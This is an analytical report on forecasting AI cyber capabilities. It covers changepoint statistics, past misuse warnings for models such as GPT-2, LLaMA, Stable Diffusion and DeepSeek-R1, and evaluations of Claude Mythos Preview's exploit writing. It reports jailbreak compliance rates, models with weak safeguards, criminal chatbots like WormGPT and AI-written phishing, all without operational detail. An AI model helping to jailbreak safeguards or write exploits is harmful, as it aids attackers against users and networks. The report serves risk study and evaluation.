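### What the next models can settle

The three readings imply very different time horizons a year after the release. Suppose the old doubling time is 4.7 months, AISI's February estimate, and set the trend's time horizon for release day to 1. If later models return to trend, the horizon after a year is $2^{12/4.7}$, or 5.9. If the seven-month lead lasts, it is $2^{19/4.7}$, or 16.5. If the horizon now doubles every three months, it starts at $2^{7/4.7}$, or 2.8, and doubles four times to reach about 45.

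| Reading | Months ahead of the old trend after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Lasting jump | 7 | 7 | 7 | 16.5 |
| New 3-month doubling time | 8.7 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 45 |

With a 16% chance of a break, split evenly between the last two rows, the most likely figure is still 5.9, but the average is about 9.8. More than a third of that average comes from the 8% chance of a faster rate. A forecaster who reports only one number should say whether it is the most likely figure or the average. The faster rate also has the least evidence to constrain it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explores a scenario in which horizons double every month after Mythos Preview, which would multiply them by 4,096 in a year, but acknowledges that Mythos Preview might simply be an outlier.

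One more model would help a lot in distinguishing scatter from a break in the trend. If the next model also measures seven months ahead of the old trend line, the probability of a break rises from 16% to about 39%, and a third such result raises it to about 72%. If the next model falls on the old line, the probability drops to about 9%. These figures allow the jump to be any size and treat each model's error as independent, so a flaw in the tests that favors every new model would make the second result much weaker evidence. Distinguishing a lasting jump from a faster rate of progress takes longer. After three months, the forecasts for the two differ by less than two months of progress, which is smaller than the scatter, and they don't differ by seven months until about a year has passed.

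Epoch's data include two releases that beat the trend by similar margins but were followed by different results. GPT-4 was about six months ahead of the line for non-reasoning models when it came out in March 2023. Its record stood for almost a year, and when Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it, the frontier was about five months behind the line. In September 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini came out seven or eight months ahead of the same line, still within the 90% range for the next record. Its successor, o1, came out three months later and was almost sixteen months ahead, far outside the range. A forecaster at the time could hardly have distinguished the two cases by the first result alone, and would have had a rougher estimate of the trend, because Epoch fitted the line afterward.

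Statisticians have automated this kind of waiting. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) assigns a probability to each possible time since the last change and updates those probabilities with each observation. Other methods search past data for the best point at which to split the trend line in two. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' judgment about which experiments are worth running, considers only breakpoints with at least three models on each side. Under that rule, the first model after a break isn't enough to confirm it.

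Quicker tests are possible, but they can raise many false alarms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated AI progress and tried to detect a doubling of its speed. Their method usually caught the change within two or three months, but when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose the prior probability of a real acceleration is 10% and the method catches nine in ten of them. An alarm would then be genuine only about 21% of the time. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while larger accelerations were only slightly easier to catch.

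### Headlines and quiet months

Models that make headlines mostly scored high, and part of a high score is usually luck. In the worked example with measurement error, a model from an unbroken trend has a 3.7% chance of appearing seven or more months ahead of it. If ten comparable models come out in a year, there is about a 31% chance that at least one will appear that far ahead. If five laboratories each release a model that is on trend apart from scatter, the best of the five will appear about four and a half months ahead on average.

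A record-setting model has the advantage of being the best of several, and how to correct for that depends on the trend line it is compared with. A trend fitted to record-setting models already includes this advantage, so the comparison is roughly fair, and a further discount would correct for the same thing twice. The comparison is unfair if the trend is fitted to all the leading models. A forecaster who applies Bayes' rule to every release doesn't need a correction, but updating only on the surprising releases biases the forecast.

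Developers also choose which results to highlight. OpenAI described Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields, but Lee reports that it scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by deciding in advance which test to watch.

A chart of records leaves out disappointing releases, so the only evidence against a break may be a stretch of time without a new record, which the forecaster has to look for. To check whether counting only records affected its conclusions, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with every main numbered model from three large developers, including those that set no record, and with a series that carries the best score forward day by day.

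A few months without a new record are weak evidence of a slowdown. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new records on the index came every seven or eight weeks on average. By September 1, 2026, there had been none for twelve weeks, and the best score was more than two months behind the trend line. If records arrive at random at the earlier average rate, a gap that long has about a 20% chance of occurring. Astra then brought the best score back to the trend line. GPT-4 stayed at the top much longer, for a year, and a forecaster who kept projecting rapid gains from its launch would have had good reason to stop well before that year ended.

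### What a benchmark trend leaves out

A release can also matter for reasons unrelated to its score, mainly by changing who has access to a capability. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Such a model doesn't affect the frontier trend, because it sets no record. But it could matter more than a new record to a forecast of attacks, because developers can't withdraw a downloaded model or cut off users who misuse it.

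The same updating rule applies here, with a different baseline. If open-weight models usually trail by six or seven months, a forecaster who sees a closed model with a new skill should already expect an open one to have it about half a year later. An open model that arrives on that schedule should barely change the forecast, but one that matches the frontier after two months should change it more. So should a steep fall in price, or a developer's decision to offer widely what it had limited to selected partners.

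A forecaster who revises only when a new model is released can miss important changes. AISI got markedly better results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first, and noted that such updates can shift estimates of the frontier on their own.

### When to act on a small probability

*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) lists short delay and few false positives among the qualities of a useful detector. These conflict because a detector sensitive enough to catch a change early will also raise more false alarms. The right sensitivity depends on how much harm a late alarm and a false alarm would each do. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the trend has broken, it is worth taking when the probability of a break is above *C*/*L*.

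Suppose Quillbox's vendor can bring forward a security review of its code for $200,000, and expects this to save $2 million if a break has happened and nothing otherwise. The review is worth buying if the chance of a break is above 10%, so a 16% chance is enough. Rewriting the program's oldest parts would cost $1 million for the same expected saving, so it should wait until the chance is above 50%. Another model seven months ahead would raise the probability to 39%, which is still too low, and the one after that would raise it to 72%. The $2 million figure has to allow for the chance that attackers never get the model or don't use it. Otherwise, the vendor will overspend.

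The argument for reacting early is strongest when the precaution is easy and reversible and the harm could come before the next model does. But when the chance of a break is 16%, about five in six precautions will be for breaks that never happen, and a security team that has worked several weekends for nothing may ignore the next alarm. That risk grows with repeated use and should be counted in *C*. Forecasters also shouldn't raise the probability just because a missed break would do more harm than an unneeded precaution. The vendor should go ahead with the review but still put the chance of a break at 16%, because someone else weighing a different precaution may need the same number.

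## How did warnings about releases from 2019 to 2025 turn out?

A forecaster who has measured how far a model is from the trend still has to judge whether anyone will misuse it, and how soon. Past warnings offer some guidance if the forecaster asks the same questions about each: what harm people predicted, who predicted it, by when they expected it, who had access to the model, and what anyone later measured.

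Most of the predicted surges did not happen when people expected. But illegal images did surge after the release of Stable Diffusion, and voice-clone fraud grew without any well-known release.

### GPT-2: the right harms, years early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but withheld the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the malicious uses it feared, including misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI did not say when it expected these uses or what measurement would show whether they had happened, but it promised to discuss its release decision again in six months.

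In 2019, OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The restriction was already weakening by then because, as CSET recounts, several researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part, and one planned to publish the result in open defiance of OpenAI.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far." OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Holding back the largest version may not have mattered much. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version that anyone could download from August.

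People have since put later models to all of these uses. Before the UK election of July 2024, for example, a Russian-linked operation pasted real news stories into chatbots and published slanted rewrites. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) notes that many of the articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot and so attracted little engagement. OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse, but they became widespread several years later than 2020. A forecaster would have been wrong to expect widespread misuse that year, or to treat its absence as proof that it would never come.

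### LLaMA: a leak that tested two predictions

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it within about a week. Anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*).

gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish telling people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing." In June two US senators wrote to Meta about the model's potential for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, in a letter that Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) reproduces. Neither warning had a deadline.

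Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected much less misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, they pointed out that slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years with no documented malicious use outside research. They argued that writing lies was never the expensive part of a disinformation campaign, and that spammers mainly struggle to find the few people who will fall for a scam. Unusually, they also proposed a test: if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months, people should rethink the risk.

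Narayanan and Kapoor were right about disinformation. Looking back after the 2024 elections, they found no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or other language models to persuade voters on a large scale. Their test works less well for fraud, because criminals can run LLaMA on their own computers, where no company keeps a log, and a well-written phishing email from a model looks much like one from a human. They thought hidden misuse unlikely because other kinds had come to light quickly, such as students' essays and bot-written submissions to a science fiction magazine. But teachers and editors received that material directly and had good reason to complain, whereas a fraud victim may never learn that a machine wrote the message.

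Criminals did take up AI for phishing, though not necessarily with the leaked model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes leaked chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. It also cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on ordinary ones. The senators may have been right that a company could control a closed model more easily than an open one, but at least some criminals used ChatGPT, a closed model.

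### ChatGPT malware and WormGPT

Some warnings about ChatGPT did include a time frame. In a survey that the security company BlackBerry published in February 2023, 51% of 1,500 IT decision-makers expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year, and 71% thought foreign states might already be using it maliciously.

A year later, the second belief looked better supported than the first. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for research, translation, coding help and drafting phishing messages, but Microsoft had not identified any significant attack that relied on the models. The first belief is hard to score even with a deadline, because "credited to ChatGPT" could cover anything from a phishing email to a complete piece of malware.

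WormGPT, a chatbot that its developer sold to criminals, drew similar warnings in July 2023. The email security company SlashNext tried it and warned that it would let people with little skill carry out convincing email fraud against businesses. Its developer had reportedly built it on GPT-J, a model freely available since 2021. A forecaster watching for new model releases would have had none to react to, because demand for such a tool had changed more than the technology. ChatGPT had just shown a very large audience, including criminals, what a chatbot could do.

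The developer shut WormGPT down within weeks after press attention, and other sellers reused the name for tools built on other models. CSIS reports that two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that come from templates WormGPT generated. So criminals used it, at least to some extent, and got defective code. The warnings had been about convincing emails, which nobody has counted reliably.

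### The 2024 elections

Warnings about election deepfakes in 2024 had a deadline because voting days are fixed. In January, the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and argued that AI was making it worse. The tools were already easy to access. That same month, New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The person who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

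In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED*'s worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Many of these involved candidates improving their own campaign material, including one with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the United States, one project found fakes made by ordinary editing seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

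The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, counted only cases of AI-generated content that went viral. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the institute confirmed 16 in the UK election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The institute found far more in the US campaign, though it still called the volume moderate. It also traced how some of the American fakes spread. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the spread of a parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk reshared it, and the ten accounts that did most to spread another fake included three news outlets and a fact-checking organization.

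These counts are probably too low, and nobody knows by how much. In *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report that they spent months building an archive of AI use in US political communication and ended up with 71 examples. Campaign consultants sent them very little, and Meta's and Google's political ad archives had no way to search for AI labels. Brennen and his colleagues think it is as premature to call the danger overblown as it was to predict disaster.

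Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *WIRED*'s list may have gaps, but note that other databases are of roughly similar size. That is less reassuring than it sounds. To estimate how many cases everyone has missed, one needs to know how many appear on two lists at once. If two teams search independently and find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, of which *m* are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

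Suppose two teams each find 70 cases. If 35 cases are on both lists, the estimated total is 140. If only 7 are, the estimate is 700. Real teams tend to find the same cases because they read the same news reports, and this overlap makes the estimate too low.

Whether warnings about deepfakes came true also depends partly on which harms are counted. Most studies asked whether deepfakes had changed an election result and found no good evidence that they had. But Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* describes other harms, such as pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which may discourage women from standing for office.

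Misuse has grown since then. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) found that people used AI in that year's elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that was harder to debunk. No comprehensive count exists for 2025, partly because the press covered the subject less, as CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes. A count based on news reports could therefore have fallen while the number of deepfakes rose.

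Campaigns in the United States also became less reluctant to use deepfakes. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that politicians were starting to doubt that voters would punish them for it. In April 2026, The American Prospect ran the headline *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). If the headline was fair, the low counts of deepfakes in 2024 poorly predicted how common they would be two years later.

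### DeepSeek-R1: weak safeguards, little evidence of use

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Much of the alarm was about competition, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The security warnings mostly concerned R1's safeguards. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them. As with LLaMA, few of the warnings included an estimate of how much extra crime to expect or by when.

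Later tests confirmed that R1's safeguards were weak. In autumn 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. The US models in the comparison complied with 8%.

But there is little public evidence of attacks with R1. The AI-run and AI-assisted intrusions of 2025 that CSIS describes in most detail involved closed models, including Claude and ChatGPT. Attackers may have preferred stronger models even though those had better safeguards. Attacks with R1 may also be less likely to be noticed, because Anthropic and OpenAI can watch how people use their models and publish reports on the accounts they close, while DeepSeek cannot see what happens on a computer where someone has installed R1.

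The open model R1 came out four months after OpenAI first previewed its own reasoning model, o1, whereas open models had typically been about a year behind closed ones. The shorter gap was a good reason to expect criminals to get future capabilities sooner, but little reason to predict a rise in attacks that spring.

### Stable Diffusion: a release followed by real harm

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download it, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images. A month later, US Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to urge the White House to act. Her letter also had no deadline, but it described harm that had already begun, citing violent and pornographic images that people had made with the model.

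The best later measurements come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse imagery online. In September 2023, thirteen months after the release, the IWF examined one dark-web forum and found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law.

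| Year | Reports the IWF confirmed as containing AI-made abuse imagery | AI-made abuse videos the IWF found |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | – |
| 2024 | 245 | 13 |
| 2025 | – | 3,440 |

Some of the increase may be due to the IWF looking harder and getting better at recognizing AI images. The 245 reports were less than 0.1% of the 291,273 reports of abuse imagery that it confirmed in 2024. The videos came from newer models than the original Stable Diffusion.

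Even so, the link to open models is stronger here than in the other cases. Researchers at Stanford and the child-safety non-profit Thorn dated the steady growth of realistic computer-generated abuse images in one online community to August 2022, the month of the release. The offenders whose discussions the IWF read favored open models that they could run offline, without any company's checks. Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for its next version that November, but it could not recall copies of the first version.

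### Voice-clone fraud: harm without a headline release

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI software. Journalists were then debating whether GPT-2 might one day be used to deceive people, but this fraud apparently used a different kind of AI.

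The tools then got better and cheaper over several years. By January 2023 researchers at Microsoft could imitate a speaker's voice from a three-second recording, and the startup ElevenLabs was offering voice cloning to the public. People misused ElevenLabs' service within days, but both announcements received far less attention than ChatGPT. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the faces and voices of supposed colleagues were fake.

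This fraud has fairly clearly grown, but nobody has reliable data on how much. The security company Pindrop reported that deepfake attempts against the call centers it protects rose during 2024 from about one a month to seven a day. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) cites a figure from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, a 456% increase in reports of AI-enabled scams. Both companies sell protection against fraud, and the 456% figure is hard to interpret without the starting number. Victims may also fail to recognize a cloned voice, or blame AI for an ordinary impersonator.

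A forecaster who revised only after major announcements would have missed all of this. Tracking the length of recording needed for a convincing clone, and the price of making one, would have been much more informative.

### Did the precautions work?

Some of these warnings led people to take precautions. If the harm then fails to appear, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have succeeded. Call a warning correct if the harm would have happened had nobody acted. Let *e* be the chance that the precautions prevented it, and *u* the chance that it happened but nobody recorded it. If a mistaken warning always leaves a clean record, then

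$$\text{odds that the warning was correct} = \text{odds before} \times \left[\,e + (1-e)\,u\,\right]$$

Suppose the forecaster initially gave the warning a 50% chance of being correct, and no harm was recorded after the release. If the precautions had only a 10% chance of working and any harm would have been detected, that probability falls to 9%. If any harm would still have been detected but the precautions had an 80% chance of working, it falls only to 44%. If the precautions had a 10% chance of working but half of such harms go unrecorded, it falls to 35%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against a warning only when the precautions were weak and the monitoring was good.

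GPT-2 and LLaMA come close to meeting the first condition. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 ended after nine months and Meta's on LLaMA failed within about a week, yet no recorded surge followed either release, so withholding the models can't explain the lack of one.

Analysts disagree about how much the precautions achieved in the 2024 elections. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives some of the credit to AI companies, which tightened their rules and monitored how people used their models. *The apocalypse that wasn’t*, from Harvard's Ash Center, calls OpenAI's enforcement ineffective, even though the company automatically rejected 250,000 requests for images of candidates.

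Comparing US states is one of the few ways to test laws on AI in election material. Twenty states had such laws by the end of 2024, most of them new. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* found no documented case of enforcement and no clear sign that unlabeled deepfakes were rarer in those states. In Indiana, a candidate for governor aired an ad containing an altered image without the required disclaimer, then added the disclaimer and kept running the ad.

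Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are also evidence that the companies' restrictions did not have a large effect. If each deceptive fake would have cost a few hundred dollars to make without AI, a chatbot's refusal could not have stopped anyone determined to make one. It might still have discouraged people who wanted to make thousands of them.

Other precautions are harder to dismiss. Within days of the New Hampshire call, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Poynter, 2024), and it later fined the consultant responsible for the call $6 million. No similar call attracted comparable attention that year. The penalty may have deterred imitators, or the trick may never have been worth much. The ban covered the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected states to compare.

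### Timing, access and a very small sample

| Case | Deadline in the warning | Who had access | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None | Partners, then anyone after nine months | No misuse found that year |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | None | Anyone | Thousands of illegal images within thirteen months |
| LLaMA, 2023 | None | Approved researchers, then anyone within about a week | No disinformation surge; fraud not counted |
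| ChatGPT malware, 2023 | One year | Anyone with an account | States used it for support tasks; no significant attack identified |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Election days | Anyone | Few recorded cases; no result known to have changed |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Mostly none | Anyone | Weak safeguards confirmed; little evidence of attacks |

When warnings were wrong, it was usually because harm came later than predicted. OpenAI listed phishing as a possible misuse years before criminals routinely used language models for it. So if little harm appears in the first year after a release, a forecaster should lower the estimate of harm for the next few months by more than the estimate for the next five years.

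Anyone could download LLaMA, R1 and Stable Diffusion, but only Stable Diffusion was followed by a large, measured increase in harm. This is probably because attackers already had alternatives to the other two. Propagandists could hire a writer and phishers could use ChatGPT, while people who wanted illegal images had few other ways to generate them, since the companies running image services tried to block such requests. Making the images was also a crime in itself, so offenders did not need to reach an audience or fool a victim. When the next open model comes out, a forecaster should ask what it lets attackers do that they could not already do at a similar price.

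Six cases are too few to establish how often warnings come true. If one of the six came true and the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to 64%. The sample is far from random, because people remember the loudest warnings, and Stable Diffusion is on the list partly because its harm is well documented. The classification is also debatable, since someone who allowed five years instead of one for GPT-2's warning to come true would count it as mostly right.

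A warning with a stated probability is easier to score, but a single outcome is still weak evidence of its accuracy. In early 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025) estimated a roughly 10 to 30% chance that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the next general election. Canada voted that April without such a failure. Suppose the agency meant 20% and a more alarmed forecaster had said 50%. The outcome had an 80% chance under the first forecast and 50% under the second, so it favors the agency's forecast by a factor of only 1.6. Five such elections, all uneventful, would be needed to favor it by ten to one.

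Only the ChatGPT and R1 cases, and part of the LLaMA case, directly concern cyberattacks, and all the models involved were far weaker than those of 2026. False alarms about GPT-2 are poor evidence about a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious zero-days by the time Anthropic announced it.

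## Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview was probably a real jump in one skill, writing exploits. Models from other developers reached a similar level within months. It was also better than earlier models at finding flaws, but spending on searches for them surged at the same time, so the model's own contribution is hard to measure.

### The announcement and the reaction

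Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that had survived decades of human review, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that was 27 years old. Before any wide release, Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix the most important software and to have safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model.

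Project Glasswing was the plan for using that time. Anthropic gave eleven organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model to search for flaws, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

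Outsiders could check very little at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept their details secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings, which would later let readers confirm that Anthropic already had those findings in April.

Governments took the announcement seriously. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months (CyberScoop, *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities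 from malicious users. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable another model, Fable 5, worldwide.

Commentators disagreed. Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the balance between offense and defense had "fundamentally changed" and that efforts to contain the technology would probably fail. *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (WVU E-News, 2026) reports that the academic Mohammad Ahmad thought the model's capabilities remarkable but not enough to change the rules of cybersecurity. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

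Few of the predictions had dates. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous," but did not say how long it would last. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues predicted on May 22, 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

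Goldstein also repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. On April 30, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

### Epoch AI's index

In June, Epoch AI tested the claim of a leap by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Its general index rests on a simple model of test scores, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the cyber index uses a modified version:

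$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores at once puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests.

By this measure, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. After allowing for GPT-5.5's slightly later release, and assuming the errors are independent, there is about a one-in-seven chance that GPT-5.5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview. The true chance is probably lower because some of the error is shared, since a misplaced trend line would shift both results alike.

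The index is narrower than its name suggests, because most of its benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits and only one is explicitly about defense. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new exploit benchmarks, AISI's simulated networks, and a set of financial programs that run on a blockchain. Many of the scores came from the developers' own reports. Scoring rules also varied, with some tests counting only the first attempt and others counting a task as solved if any of eight or twelve attempts worked.

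In the earlier worked example, a seven-month lead with about this much measurement error raised the forecast probability of a break from 10% to 16%. Adding GPT-5.5's three-month lead raises it only to about 17%, because a lead of that size is almost equally likely whether or not the trend has broken. Together, the two results justified taking a break seriously in April and May, but not assuming one.

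### Two versions under one name

People who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 reached opposite conclusions partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early checkpoint, saved before Anthropic had finished developing the model, and the other was the stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Some evaluators tested only the early checkpoint and correctly found it very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic was worried about the stronger version.

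Saturated tests also hid the difference. In the formula above, if *a* is 1, a model whose ability is three units above a test's difficulty scores 95%, and one five units above scores 99%. A few faulty tasks are enough to hide that gap. Epoch AI found such faults in two of its benchmarks and lowered their maximum possible scores to 95% and 65% to allow for them.

A related problem is that the differences between models on AISI's hardest short tasks were within the noise. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts that gap within the margin of error. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks earlier that month, so Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

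### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The later checkpoint did better and was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

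| Model | The Last Ones solved | Cooling Tower solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. No other model had completed Cooling Tower, so the results there make it more likely that the later checkpoint really was better.

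These ranges were easier targets than most large companies. The model started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges had no defenders watching and lacked the defensive software found on many real networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result is therefore more relevant to forecasts about small businesses with poor security than to forecasts about banks.

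In May, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. By July it ranked their results among the largest jumps it had observed since it began testing, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Writing exploits

The evidence for a jump is clearest in exploit writing. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

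Two academic benchmarks released in the following weeks showed the same pattern. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control with 21 of them. No other model did so with any in the standard setup, though one did with two using proprietary supporting software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, but Cheng and colleagues checked the results and transcripts for ExploitBench.

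On a very hard test, scores stay near zero until a model's ability approaches the difficulty of the tasks, and then they climb quickly. A tenfold rise in successes therefore does not mean that a model is ten times as skilled, or years ahead of trend. Epoch AI's index corrects for this effect, so it translated results like the one on ExploitGym into a lead of about seven months. Forecasters should give that estimate more weight than the raw counts.

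### Finding flaws

In its announcement, Anthropic also claimed a leap in finding flaws, but much cheaper models could recognize some of the same ones. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one recovered the full chain of reasoning for the harder OpenBSD flaw. AISLE, the company Fort founded, had a commercial interest in the result because it runs its own AI system for finding flaws.

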